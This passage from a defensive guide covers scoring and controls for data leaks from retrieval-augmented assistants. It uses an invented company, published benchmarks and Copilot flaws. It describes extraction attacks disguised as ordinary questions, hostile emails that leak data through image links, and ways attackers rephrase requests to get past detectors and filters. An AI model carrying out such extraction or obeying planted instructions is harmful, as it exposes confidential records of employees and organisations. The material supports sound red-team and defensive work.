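No misuse is known, which is encouraging but not conclusive. In several of these attacks, the final request came from Microsoft's own servers, where a customer's security staff would be unlikely to see it. Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak is stronger evidence than the discoverers' statements about the later flaws.

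The companies that found the flaws also sell security products. Cato offers AI red teaming and protection for AI applications, Ravia recommends Aim's own safeguards in the article describing the flaw, and Varonis invites readers to book a demonstration. These companies benefit when customers worry about Copilot, while Microsoft benefits from reassuring them. This is a reason to discount words such as "weapon" and "breakthrough", but not the flaws, which Microsoft took seriously enough to repair.

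Cato's complaint therefore seems fair as a criticism of how Microsoft has handled outbound channels, but unproven as a judgement of Copilot's overall safety. To test overall safety, an independent team would have to attack successive versions with the same budget and record how many attempts it needed to get data out, much as LLMail-Inject did for its defences. Neither Microsoft nor the discoverers have published such a comparison.

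## Scoring the results

Testers can compare two versions of an assistant fairly only if they count the results in the same way. In one published experiment, the same attack scored 100% by one measure and 9.2% by another. Testers should choose their measures before they see any results and name them in the report.

### The measures

The simplest measure is the attack success rate:

attack success rate = attempts judged successful / all attempts

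A pass-or-fail score suits the permission test, where each pair has only those two outcomes. It is too crude for an extraction attack, because an answer that reveals one chunk counts the same as one that reveals five. *LeakDojo* instead uses coverage, trigger rate and cumulative leakage, and adds a recovery rate. In the formulas below, *N* is the number of queries and *k* is the number of chunks the search returns for each query, so the attack could retrieve at most *k* × *N* chunks.

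| Measure | Formula | What it leaves out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coverage | distinct chunks retrieved / (*k* × *N*) | Whether the model revealed any of them |
| Trigger rate | queries whose answer reveals at least one retrieved chunk / *N* | How many chunks each answer revealed, and whether they were new |
| Cumulative leakage | distinct chunks revealed / (*k* × *N*) | The size of the index and the sensitivity of the text |
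| Recovery rate | share of the best-copied chunk that appears in unbroken runs of at least 50 tokens, averaged over successful queries | Every query that failed |

The recovery rate can be high even when little has leaked. When RAG-Thief attacked GPT-5.1 on the Enron emails, its recovery rate was 96.4%, but its cumulative leakage was 3.3%. The model rarely copied anything, but when it did, it copied nearly the whole email.

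If 200 queries to the invented company's assistant reach 60% coverage, they retrieve 600 distinct chunks out of a possible 1,000. With a trigger rate of 50%, the model reveals about 300 of them. The cumulative leakage is 30%, but 300 chunks are only 1.5% of the 20,000 in the index. The estimate of 300 assumes that a successful query reveals all five of its chunks and that new chunks are as likely to be revealed as repeated ones, but testers can get the true count from the logs.

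An attack's score and the percentage of the collection it took are both correct, and a report needs both, along with the number of chunks. Pirates of the RAG scored 88.3% on the Enron emails but took only 0.15% of that collection. With the same model, it scored 50.1% on a medical collection and took about 501 of 3,633 documents, or 13.8%. The lower-scoring attack therefore took a share roughly 90 times as large.

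### Deciding whether an answer revealed a chunk

All of these measures except coverage depend on a test of whether an answer revealed a particular chunk. *LeakDojo* uses a lexical test, which compares wording. The test, ROUGE-L recall, finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the answer and the chunk, with gaps allowed, and divides its length by the length of the chunk. A chunk counts as revealed if the result is above 0.5.

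Recall does not depend on how much other text the answer contains. The F1 score, a common alternative, also penalises the extra text, so it can miss chunks that were copied in full. If an answer consists of five complete chunks of 500 tokens each, every chunk has a recall of 1 but a precision of only 0.2, because it makes up a fifth of the answer. Its F1 score is 2 × 1 × 0.2 / (1 + 0.2), or 0.33. A tester who compared the chunks one at a time, with a cutoff of 0.5, would record no leak.

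The cutoff often matters little, because models that follow a copying instruction tend to copy whole chunks. On *LeakDojo*'s scientific collection, raising the cutoff from 0.3 to 0.9 changed the cumulative leakage of the Pirates of the RAG attack on o4-mini from 52.1% to 52.0%. But for an attack that used random web text on the Enron emails, the same change lowered the score from 24.8% to 12.0%.

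Paraphrase is a bigger problem. If the assistant reveals a salary from a 400-word pay review in a sentence that shares eight words with the review, recall is 2% and the lexical test misses the leak.

A semantic test compares embeddings instead, so it can detect the same content in different words. However, two HR letters written from the same template may have very similar embeddings even if they concern different people, and a wrong salary may score almost as well as the right one. Qi, Sahu and colleagues report both kinds of score because each can miss leaks that the other detects.

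Their results for IKEA, the attack that asks ordinary-looking questions, show how much the choice matters. These are its scores on medical conversations, with a filter on incoming questions that failed to stop it:

| What the score measures | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Queries that retrieved target content and got an informative answer | 100% |
| Similarity of meaning between answers and retrieved text | 55.9 out of 100 |
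| Coverage | 52.0% |
| Similarity of wording | 10.9 out of 100 |
| Distinct chunks that the answers reproduced closely enough in meaning, as a share of the maximum | 9.2% |

The benchmark calls the 100% figure an attack success rate, but an employee who asked a normal question and got a useful answer would also count as a success. The wording score understates the leak because it misses knowledge extracted in different words. *Silent Leaks* (Wang, Qu and colleagues, 2026), which introduced IKEA, found that a substitute system built from the extracted answers performed close to the original, so a competitor could get most of the knowledge without the original text.

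For documents whose facts must stay secret, the invented company's testers list the protected facts in each canary before the test, then count how many the assistant reveals. This takes longer than running a similarity program, but it measures leaks of the information the disclosure policy protects.

### A score that rose when a defence was added

In the benchmark by Qi, Sahu and colleagues, IKEA's average coverage is 24.5% without a defence and 31.3% with a defence that discards chunks whose similarity to the query is below a cutoff. It seems unlikely that discarding chunks would help an attacker retrieve more of them.

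If the benchmark's score rises under a defence, the denominator is a likely cause. The score is the number of distinct chunks divided by the number of chunks retrieved, and the defence reduces the number retrieved. Suppose an attack retrieves 600 chunks, of which 150 are distinct, for a score of 25%. If a defence cuts this to 300 chunks, of which 120 are distinct, the score rises to 40% although the attacker got fewer distinct chunks.

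The published numbers don't fit this explanation. Each attack had 200 queries with three chunks each, for a maximum of 600 chunks. When DGEA attacked a collection of Pokémon descriptions protected by the same defence, only one query succeeded, and its coverage was 0.5%, or three chunks out of 600. If the researchers had divided by the number of chunks that got past the defence, the score would have been close to 100%. They evidently kept 600 as the denominator in both conditions.

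The rise seems to come from an inconsistent entry. One table lists IKEA's score on the medical conversations without a defence as 14.5%, but another table and the paper's text list it as 46.0%. The higher figure is more plausible, because IKEA scored 44.5% and 46.5% with two defences that act only after the search. With 46.0%, the average without a defence becomes 32.4%, and the defence reduces it slightly, to 31.3%. The correction would also put IKEA ahead of CopyBreak, which averaged 26.5%.

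The copying score in the same tables is misleading because its denominator includes only chunks that the search returned. For DGEA on the Pokémon collection, the score was 100 both with and without the defence, even though the defence cut the share of successful queries from 100% to 0.5%. One successful query was enough for a score of 100. Readers can spot this if the report gives the counts behind each percentage.

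### What a clean result rules out

Suppose all 70 forbidden pairs in the invented company's permission test pass. If a share *p* of such pairs would really fail, the chance that *n* independent pairs all pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a filter has no failures in 70 pairs, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 4.2%. A filter that failed on 4.2% of pairs would still produce a clean test about one time in 20.

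The testers asked five differently phrased questions about each of those pairs, 350 in all. The five phrasings are not independent trials, so putting 350 into the formula would wrongly lower the bound to 0.9%. Even 70 may be too many. The test tried each of 35 restricted canaries from two forbidden accounts. If a canary loses its label, both accounts can read it, so for this kind of fault there are only 35 independent trials and the bound is 8.2%.

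Reducing the bound to 1% would take 299 independent pairs, but a sample that size can still miss a rare fault. The grievance file that lost its label made up 12 of the index's 20,000 chunks, and a random sample of 299 chunks would miss all 12 about 84% of the time. The bound also applies only to documents that resemble the canaries. If the testers planted none in an old shared mailbox, a clean result provides no evidence about the mailbox.

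### Repeated attempts and repeated runs

A language model can refuse a request once and grant the same request later. If each attempt has an independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. A 1% chance per attempt may be enough for an attacker who can automate the attempts, since 200 of them give about an 87% chance of at least one success.

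The formula can mislead when some questions are more likely to work than others. An average success rate of 1% might mean that every question works 1% of the time, or that one question in 100 always works and the rest never do. In the second case, the share of questions that work stays at 1% however often they are repeated. Real systems probably fall between the two.

*The Great Pretender* (2026) describes SABER, which models this spread with a Beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities. SABER can predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts from 100 samples. For example, a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9 has an average of 1% but gives most questions almost no chance of success. Over 200 attempts, it predicts success on about 27% of questions, compared with 87% if every question had the same 1% chance.

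Some reports count single attempts and others count any success within several tries. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, liken comparing the two to judging one medical treatment by survival after three years and another by survival after two. Suppose one supplier reports that 20% of single attempts leak data, and another that 60% of targets leak within ten tries. If every try has the same independent chance of success, the second system leaks less often, because 60% over ten tries works out to about 9% per try. The first system's 20% per try would become 89% over ten.

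Chance also affects a whole run. A trigger rate of 50% measured over 200 independent queries has a 95% margin of error of about seven percentage points. The difference between two such runs has a margin of about ten points, so an apparent drop from 50% to 45% after adding a new control may well be luck. Results from feedback-driven attacks can vary even more, so the invented company's testers run each important attack three times before a change and three times after, and report all six results.

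### Errors of automatic judges

When an attack produces hundreds of answers, testers often use a judge, a second program that decides whether each answer counts as a successful attack. Most research on judges concerns harmful answers rather than leaks. Success is harder to define for harmful answers, so the error rates from that research may not apply to leaks, though the types of error probably do.

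*What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compared eight judges on the same 1,040 answers, of which people had labelled 48 (4.6%) as successful attacks. The attack success rates based on the judges' verdicts ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges agreed on 928 answers, but 39 of the 48 successes were among the 112 on which they disagreed. One judge scored answers from 1 to 5. Its attack success rate was 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted as successes, and 1.3% when only 5s did.

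A judge can also produce roughly the right success rate while misidentifying which answers were successes. OpenAI's moderation tool missed 35 of the 48 successes and wrongly counted 45 other answers. Its total would therefore be 58 successes, or 5.6%, fairly close to the human figure, although only 13 were real. Testers need to check individual verdicts as well as the total.

Searching for refusal phrases can be worse still. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated harmful requests without changing them. A check for refusal phrases gave a 100% success rate, a model judge gave 50%, and an informal manual review gave about 42%. In a leak test, an answer that doesn't refuse may still be made up, with no connection to any document.

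Repeated attempts also make false alarms more likely. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers, the chance of at least one false alarm in 200 attempts on a system that never leaks is again about 87%. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) criticises the usual practice of declaring success as soon as the judge flags one sample. It recommends collecting several flagged answers for each target, and finds that the success rates of several attacks fall considerably after correction for the judge's false alarms.

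The example company's testers read every answer that the judge flags and a random sample of the rest. Suppose the judge flags 20 of 350 answers and the testers confirm that 14 of them are leaks. They then read 110 of the 330 unflagged answers and find one leak, which suggests there are about three among all 330. Their best estimate is therefore 17 leaks, about two of which they haven't found.

*When Scanners Lie* (2026) proposes a cruder margin for cases where nobody can check so many answers. The margin is the judge's error rate for a given type of attack, added to and subtracted from the measured success rate. If a judge is right 90% of the time, a measured rate of 30% becomes a range of 20 to 40%, which is wide enough even if all the errors are in the same direction. The error rate depended more on the type of attack than on the model under attack, so testers can reuse the margin for the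 same judge and type of attack when they test another model.

An exact match with a canary string is the strongest evidence because it requires no judgement about meaning. If the string contains eight random digits, a model has a one in 100 million chance of producing them with each guess. The question must not contain the string, or the assistant might repeat it from there. In *Detecting RAG Extraction Attack via Dual-Path Runtime Integrity Game*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues apply the same principle to a running system by embedding canaries in the retrieved chunks.

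Finding no match is much weaker evidence, because a model can leave the string out, or an attacker can ask it to put spaces between the digits or encode the text. The testers' program should remove spaces and decode common formats before it searches, and people still need to look for the invented facts.

### From rates to severity

A high rate doesn't necessarily mean a serious leak. The 12 grievance chunks are 0.06% of the invented company's index, and the 300 chunks in the extraction example are 1.5%. Few people at the company would consider the second finding 25 times as bad.

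The company rates each finding on five factors: the sensitivity of the data, the access an attacker needs, the effort the attack takes, how reliably it works, and the chance that someone notices it.

| | Grievance file with a lost label | General collection copied with a stolen password | Hostile email, stopped by the image block |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | Names and settlement sums | Mostly handbook text, with some licensed pages | Legal documents |
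| Access needed | Any staff account | One staff password | An outside email address |
| Effort | One plain question | 200 questions | One email, then a wait |
| Repeatability | Worked from both accounts | About half of the queries | About 1.8% of lawyers' questions if the block fails |
| Detection | No alert | Heavy use visible in the logs | Not yet tested |
| Rating | Critical | Medium | High |

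Nothing leaked, but the hostile email still gets a high rating because only one setting prevented the leak and the attacker needs almost no access. Testers should explicitly report it as a near miss.

The company bases the starting level on sensitivity, then moves the rating up or down for the other factors, with a sentence of explanation. Multiplying 1-to-5 scores for each factor would give a falsely precise result, because nobody knows whether a 4 for sensitivity is twice as bad as a 2. A low score for effort could also cancel out a very sensitive file. HR and legal judge the sensitivity of their own documents, the red team judges the effort, and the blue team judges detection. People will still disagree, as Microsoft and the US National Vulnerability Database did over SearchLeak.

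Testers can measure effort more exactly by counting tokens than by counting questions. On the Enron emails with Qwen-3-8B, *LeakDojo* recorded about 1 million tokens of attack computation for RAG-Thief (about 1,570 per leaked email) and 311,000 for Pirates of the RAG (about 440 per leaked email). Either attack is cheap at current prices, so computing costs are unlikely to deter anyone who already has a password.

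### What a report must state

Published leakage figures are hard to compare because, as Xu and colleagues point out, studies use incompatible units, such as AUC for membership inference and exact matches for extraction. They propose a minimum reporting card called SLOT, after its first four entries: the surface the attacker uses, the layer of defence that should protect it, the security objective at stake and the target. The target is either something fixed in advance, such as a known document, or a total to maximise over many queries, such as the amount of unknown text extracted.

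This is how the invented company might fill in the card for its extraction test.

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Surface and layer | Extraction by questions; access control and confidentiality |
| Objective and target | Confidentiality; as much unknown text as possible |
| Attacker's knowledge and access | A warehouse account, final answers only, no knowledge of the embedding model |
| Budget | 200 queries per run, five chunks each |
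| System tested | Live assistant on a stated date, with model version, search settings and active controls; 20,000 chunks |
| Assumptions | The thief can use the account for a full day |
| Adaptive attack | Yes; testers knew the controls and reworded refused queries |
| Leakage and cost | Average of 300 distinct chunks per run: 30% of the maximum, 1.5% of the index |
| Usefulness | 96 of 100 ordinary questions answered correctly |
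| Delay | Typical answer in four seconds |
| Uncertainty | Three runs: 262, 297 and 341 chunks |

The entries for usefulness and delay prevent a supplier from claiming success with an assistant that refuses everything or takes a minute to answer. The entry on adaptive attacks is particularly informative because Xu and colleagues found that researchers had tested few defences against attackers who knew about them.

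For a leak test, the card also needs to include the similarity test and cutoff used to decide that a chunk had leaked, how often the judge was wrong on answers that people checked, and whether a success means one attempt or the best of several. The report should also give the severity rating and the reasons for it. If two reports differ in any of these respects, the company can rerun one of the tests under the other's conditions. With 200 queries at ten seconds each, this takes just over half an hour.

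## Controls that prevent or limit leaks

An organisation can put a control at every stage of a retrieval-augmented assistant, from choosing the documents to displaying the answer. No single control blocks all four leak routes, and nearly all of them reduce what ordinary users can get from the assistant. The blue team therefore has to decide which controls to rely on and which to treat as extra protection. It helps to ask whether an attacker could change a control's decision by choosing different words.

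| Control | What makes the decision | Can the attacker's wording change it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leaving a document out | People, before any question | No |
| Permission filter | Code, from the user's identity and the access list | No |
| Similarity threshold | Code, from an embedding model's score | Yes |
| Question detector | A language model or classifier | Yes |
| System instructions | The model that writes the answer | Yes |
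| Summariser | A language model | Yes |
| Output filter | Usually code that compares texts | Yes |
| Outbound block | Code, from the destination address | No, unless an approved site forwards data |
| Synthetic copy | A model that rewrites the documents in advance | No |

Similarity thresholds and most output filters are less dependable than a permission filter. Ordinary code applies their rules exactly, but it applies them to text that the attacker has helped to write.

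### Documents and labels

A document that never enters the index can't leak through the assistant. The invented company could leave out its files on planned deals, which only about ten people need. Those ten would have to search the legal folders themselves, as they did before the assistant existed. Leaving out the whole HR collection would inconvenience staff far more, because HR officers use it every day.

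All other documents must enter the index with the right permissions. Microsoft's indexing software can copy these automatically from sources such as SharePoint, its document-sharing service. For sources without built-in support, the developer must supply the permissions with the text, according to Microsoft's *Query-time ACL and RBAC enforcement in Azure AI Search*. The software can also read sensitivity labels, which the search service then checks against the user's identity at each query, according to a Microsoft developer post. Neither feature can correct a mistake in the original, so a grievance file that lost its label in the document store will also lack one in the index.

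Ingestion software can also strip out text that a person wouldn't see. This barely affects users, but it misses instructions written as ordinary business prose, and it can't filter text that skips ingestion. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) warns that outside sources such as web search can insert text into the context and so enable indirect prompt injection.

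Researchers have given little attention to defending the document store. Xu and colleagues found that 42 of 64 attack papers begin there, with an attacker planting something before the search runs, but only 4 of 56 defence papers do. Two of those four trace a bad answer back to the passage that caused it, which helps only after the damage is done. These proportions are rough because experts picked the survey's 135 works from a much larger eligible set. Most of the 42 attacks also aim to make an assistant give wrong answers rather than leak information. But the same gap would let in a hostile email, so a blue team shouldn't expect to find a well-tested product for protecting the store.

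### Permission filters before and after the search

A permission filter can run before the search, so that the search ranks only chunks the user may read. It can also run afterwards and delete forbidden chunks from the results. Suppose the warehouse employee at the invented company asks what happens when a manager disputes someone's parental leave. Without a filter, the search would rank the chunks like this:

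| Rank | Chunk | Collection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Letter about a disputed leave | HR |
| 2 | Reply to that letter | HR |
| 3 | Parental leave policy | General |
| 4 | Grievance over refused leave | HR |
| 5 | Notes of a grievance meeting | HR |
| 6 | How to appeal a leave decision | General |
| 7 | Leave request form | General |

If the filter runs after the search has picked the assistant's usual five chunks, it removes all of them except the policy, which ranked third, and the employee does not get the page on appeals. If the filter runs first, the search returns the policy, the page on appeals, the form and the next two general chunks.

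Filtering chunks after retrieval can also leak information. Suppose an employee asks about closing one warehouse and the answer lists one source, while the same question about any other warehouse brings up five. The four missing sources suggest that the search found something the employee isn't allowed to read. The forbidden chunks also pass through the application before they are filtered out, and a log or cache may have kept a copy. Fetching 50 chunks and filtering them down to five would usually fix the shortage of sources, but the forbidden text would still pass through the application.

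Developers used to write these filters by hand, which Microsoft says involves work such as untangling groups within groups and changing the logic whenever someone's role changes. In the simplest method, which Microsoft still offers, the application passes the user's identity to the search as a text string, and the search excludes documents that don't match it. This works if the application always sends the right string.

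Microsoft's newer method, still in preview, takes the user's identity from their login token. The service looks up the user's groups, builds a filter from them and adds it to the query. A document passes the filter if any one of the user's permissions matches. If the service can't check permissions, for example because the group directory is down, it returns an error and no partial results. The first query may be slower than later ones because of the permission lookups.

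Two details in Microsoft's documentation are worth testing separately. Microsoft's search service handles up to 1,000 permission entries for a SharePoint file but only 32 for a file in Azure's data lake, and it may not enforce entries beyond the limit. In two preview versions from 2025, a search sent with the application's key and no user token returned every document in the index. Microsoft changed this in November 2025, and such a search now returns only content open to everyone. A tester can confirm the change by sending one query with the application's key and no user token.

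Amazon Web Services' *Document-level access controls* describes a search that filters files twice. It first uses the permissions copied from SharePoint at the last crawl, then checks each remaining candidate against SharePoint itself. The second check catches permissions that have changed since the crawl, although a change can still take about two minutes to take effect. Because the first filter removes most forbidden files, the second should seldom leave the user with too few chunks.

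AWS warns that this filter is "not a security boundary", because the service uses whatever email address the application sends without verifying who the user is. If a developer let the browser supply that address, a warehouse employee could enter the head of HR's address and get answers drawn from documents that only the head of HR should see.

Both services withhold documents when something goes wrong. Microsoft's shows the user an error. With AWS, a wrong setting silently removes the affected documents, and an expired certificate can shut everyone out. The silent failure is worse for staff, because an assistant that can't retrieve the handbook may tell them the company has no parental leave policy. Asking the assistant a few questions with known answers every day would reveal the problem.

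A good permission filter stops the first leak route almost completely and has very little effect on authorised users. It can't protect against a thief who has a lawyer's password, or a hostile email that takes effect while a lawyer is using the assistant.

### Similarity thresholds

A search for the five nearest chunks returns five even when nothing in the index is relevant. A similarity threshold discards any chunk that scores below a fixed cutoff. This is meant to limit leaks from queries designed to retrieve chunks from across the index, which often don't closely match any of them.

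Qi, Sahu and colleagues raised the cutoff in steps from −1, which lets everything through, to 0.7. The results didn't change until the cutoff passed 0. At 0.3, attacks that used random or optimised text retrieved noticeably fewer chunks, while the number retrieved by the natural-language attacks IKEA and CopyBreak fell much less. At 0.5 to 0.7, nearly all the attacks retrieved close to nothing.

A stricter similarity cutoff apparently also blocks many genuine users. In the benchmark, recall, the share of relevant chunks that a search finds, fell greatly as the cutoff rose from 0.3 to 0.7. Optimised queries clustered around a similarity of 0.2, and natural-language attacks such as IKEA around 0.4. An employee's vaguely worded question may well score no higher than the natural-language attacks, so a cutoff strict enough to stop IKEA would also leave that employee without an answer.

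A low threshold is worth having against crude attacks. With the benchmark's standard setting, DGEA's average coverage fell by more than half, to 24.0%, but CopyBreak's fell by only about four percentage points, to 22.4%. The right threshold depends on the embedding model, because scores are distributed differently from one model to another. The invented company would have to test several thresholds on a few hundred real questions, and repeat the test when it changes the model.

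### Question detectors

A question detector checks each query for signs of an attack before the search. In *LeakDojo*, a small language model sorts queries into safe, unsafe and unknown. It removes the suspicious part of an unsafe query and passes on the rest. For unknown queries, simple rules remove common phrases meant to override the system's instructions.

The detector greatly reduced leakage from ordinary attacks. On the financial collection, with DeepSeek-V3 generating the answers, it cut one attack's cumulative leakage from 57.5% to 0.2% of a possible 1,000 chunks. None of the six attacks leaked more than 2.0% with the detector on.

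When its requests were disguised as ordinary tasks, the same attack extracted 59.6% of the chunks despite the detector. Adding an output filter reduced this to 26.5%, or about 265 chunks. The detector had recognised the usual wording of an attack, which an attacker who knows this can avoid. A supplier could truthfully quote the 0.2% figure, so a buyer should ask whether the testers knew about the detector and tried to get round it.

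A detector's effectiveness also depends on what it was trained to detect. *LeakDojo* tested two ready-made models on an ordinary Pirates of the RAG attack, which leaked 48.7% without a defence. Prompt-Guard-2, designed to spot prompt injection, reduced this to 12.4%, while Llama-Guard-3, a general moderation model, left it unchanged. A request to repeat some documents isn't offensive or dangerous in itself, so a moderation model may not flag it.

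A question detector delays every query and will sometimes flag harmless ones. *LeakDojo*'s method of removing the suspicious part of a question is better for users than refusal, because someone whose question looks odd still gets some kind of answer. The benchmark by Qi, Sahu and colleagues tested a stricter version, in which a model judges whether each question is suspicious and the system refuses those that are. This blocked most attacks but missed IKEA's ordinary-looking questions.

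### System instructions

The easiest control to add is a sentence in the system instructions telling the model not to reveal raw or private text. Qi, Sahu and colleagues found that it reduced copying in most of their tests, with IKEA again the exception.

Instructing the model to protect private information requires no new software, but the model that has to follow the instruction is the same one the attacker is trying to manipulate. The instruction may also make the model refuse legitimate questions from an HR officer, since nearly all of them concern private matters. The permission filter has already confirmed that the officer may read the retrieved documents, so a second check by the model adds little in this case.

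Developers can also use the instructions to mark retrieved text as data. David C accepts that this makes injection harder. He is much more sceptical of lists of forbidden phrases, because attackers can always rephrase a request.

### Summarising

A summariser shortens the retrieved text so that less of the original can reach the user. Some systems instead tell the answering model to summarise. In the benchmark by Qi, Sahu and colleagues, this instruction reduced the copying score of a random-text attack from 100 to 4.17 on a Vietnamese medical collection, but only from 60.71 to 36.08 on a Chinese collection. The search still retrieved the same chunks in both cases, so the reduction depended on how the model responded.

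*LeakDojo* uses a separate model, which goes through the retrieved text and extracts the parts relevant to the question before the answering model sees them. The researchers measured leakage and faithfulness with and without it. These are the averages for six models:

| Collection | Leakage without summariser | Leakage with it | Faithfulness without it | Faithfulness with it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
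| Scientific | 6.4% | 0.6% | 64.4 | 35.2 |
| Financial | 17.6% | 6.8% | 71.2 | 61.0 |
| Medical | 11.4% | 7.7% | 56.4 | 52.0 |

On the scientific collection, the summariser nearly eliminated leakage but sharply reduced faithfulness. For Gemma-3-27B, leakage fell from 20.2% to 0.9% and faithfulness from 86.4 to 41.4. An assistant that strays so far from its sources is hard to recommend, even if it leaks nothing. The financial results look like a much better trade-off.

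In the medical results, leakage rose slightly for two of the six models, Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, and faithfulness improved for two, including DeepSeek-V3. The averages are therefore a poor guide to the results a particular company would get, and it would have to measure leakage and faithfulness on its own documents.

This summariser is also instructed to keep every number, date and percentage exactly as it appears. That suits questions about travel allowances, but in a pay review the numbers are the confidential part, so the summariser would keep them and discard the harmless sentences around them.

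### Output filters

An output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. The simplest filters search for fixed patterns such as bank account numbers, and ordinary code can do this reliably. Other filters block the answer if it is too similar to the retrieved text.

*LeakDojo*'s filter blocks an answer when its F1 overlap with the retrieved text is above 0.5. This choice leaves a gap, whichever way the filter makes the comparison. Suppose the search retrieves five chunks of equal length and the answer consists of *n* of them, copied in full:

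- If the filter compares the answer with one chunk at a time, F1 is 2 / (*n* + 1). It blocks one or two copied chunks but lets through three or more.
- If the filter compares the answer with all five chunks together, F1 is 2*n* / (*n* + 5). It blocks two or more chunks, but a single copied chunk scores 0.33 and passes.

This may partly explain why so much text got past the detector and the filter. With both switched on, disguised requests still leaked between 3.2% and 30.0% across the six attacks. A filter that measured recall for each chunk would close both gaps.

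A strict filter on verbatim text would also annoy employees who have a good reason to want exact wording, such as that of the parental leave policy. The invented company could apply the filter only where the disclosure policy forbids copying, as with the licensed safety manual. Even there, the assistant could still reveal the manual's facts in other words.

A filter also has to finish before any of the answer appears, or the system repeats the mistake behind SearchLeak. Users then can't read the answer as it arrives, a minor inconvenience if the wait is four seconds but irritating if it is 30.

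### Outbound channels

Blocking outbound channels limits the damage when a hostile document gets past other defences. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (August 2026) described an attack on the Grok assistant in which hidden instructions evaded text-scanning safeguards and leaked personal data through a web address. Blocking unknown addresses can prevent this kind of leak even when the instructions go undetected.

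The invented company's application code could remove every image and outside link from an answer before sending any of it to the browser, allowing only references to the company's own files. A browser rule would provide a second check. If the assistant can run programs, they should run without a network connection. If it creates files, the same code should remove outside links from those too.

Staff couldn't click through to a supplier's website or see a diagram hosted elsewhere, but the company could approve a few sites after checking that none of them forwards data. A short list is easier to check and keep correct.

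Outbound blocks do not stop a thief from copying answers off the screen, by hand or with a program. The remaining control is to limit how much one account can ask, which is part of day-to-day monitoring.

### Synthetic copies and differential privacy

An organisation can have the assistant search a rewritten copy of its documents instead of the originals. SAGE rewrites the whole collection in advance, keeping the meaning but changing the words. Qi, Sahu and colleagues tested it on their two smaller collections. It reduced the average similarity in meaning between answers and retrieved text to 53.1 out of 100, lower than with summarising or system instructions. VAGUE-GATE, which paraphrases only the sensitive details after the search, gave moderate protection because it left the surrounding text mostly unchanged.

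The benchmark puts the cost of rewriting 517,000 Enron emails at about $6,097 and the processing time at more than ten days. At its per-document costs, rewriting the invented company's 20,000 chunks would cost between about $25 and $240. A company of this size could afford that, but a lawyer who asks about a contract needs its exact words, and a rewritten clause may mean something different. The company would also have to rewrite each document again whenever that document changed.

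Rewriting alone gives no guarantee about what an attacker can learn. Differential privacy does. A process *M* that turns a collection of documents into some output is ε-differentially private if, for any two collections *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set of outputs *S*,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε × Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*]

A differentially private process adds random noise so that its output would be almost as likely without any given record. If the privacy parameter ε is 0.1, including someone's letter can make a particular output at most about 11% more likely. An attacker who sees the output can therefore learn very little about whether the letter exists or what it contains.

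The protection weakens with each question, and extraction attacks use a great many. If the system adds fresh noise to each answer, the simplest bound adds up the values of ε, so 200 answers at 0.1 each give a total of 20. Since e²⁰ is about 485 million, this bound guarantees no useful protection. More careful calculations give a smaller total, but it still grows with every question.

Making a differentially private copy of the collection, as DP-SynRAG does, avoids this because the system uses its privacy budget only once, when it makes the copy. Further questions about the copy reveal nothing more about the originals. Xu and colleagues class only two of 56 defences, DP-SynRAG and SEAL-Tag, as dealing with aggregate attacks, a category that includes leakage accumulated over many questions but also covers other attacks. SEAL-Tag tracks the personal details released over a series of questions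 so that someone can't assemble a profile from harmless-looking pieces. Only two defences deal with aggregate attacks, but 31 of the 64 attack papers have an aggregate target. Most published defences therefore address an easier problem than leakage accumulated over many questions.

Differential privacy hides whatever depends on a single record, so it is unsuitable for most questions to the HR collection, which are about a single record. HR officers could use a differentially private copy to find out which kinds of grievance are becoming more common, but not what one employee's settlement letter says. For that they need the original documents, which still require a permission filter. The privacy guarantee also covers one record at a time, so a person who appears in 12 letters gets weaker protection than a person who appears in one.

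### More detectors or less access

Some good evidence supports using layers of detectors. On the hardest level of the LLMail-Inject contest, only about half as many teams beat all four defences together as beat the best single one. In *LeakDojo*, the output filter removed more than half of what had got past the question detector. Detectors can also act where permissions can't, such as when a thief with a valid password asks for page after page of text. They also leave the assistant with the full access to documents that makes it useful.

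Adding detectors has diminishing returns. If two detectors each miss 10% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, only 1% of attacks should get past both. But an attacker who knows about them can look for wording that defeats both at once, so their mistakes are unlikely to stay unrelated. Each added check also burdens staff. Three checks that each wrongly block 1% of questions would together block about 3%, or 119 of the invented company's 4,000 questions a day.

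The alternative is to limit what the assistant can reach, so that a successful attack achieves little. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has taken this position since at least December 2025, when David C argued on its blog that designers should concentrate on "deterministic (non-LLM) safeguards". He is wary of any product that claims to stop prompt injection, and advises organisations to treat the remaining risk as permanent. He also cites a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's.

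The agency has since repeated the advice for AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions. In its May 2026 guidance, it said organisations should never give an agent unrestricted access to sensitive data, and should grant the least access for the shortest time (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*). On 20 August, after several incidents involving AI models, it issued interim advice, which it plans to replace with formal guidance. It warned against relying solely on safeguards built into a model, and recommended denying network connections by default where possible and listing the exceptions (reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*).

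These are expert judgements, but the measurements agree with them. Checking permissions on every item from a knowledge graph cut Thornton's count of forbidden items to zero, and rewording the request could not have raised it. The best question detector seemed almost as effective at first, but became less effective when someone rephrased the request.

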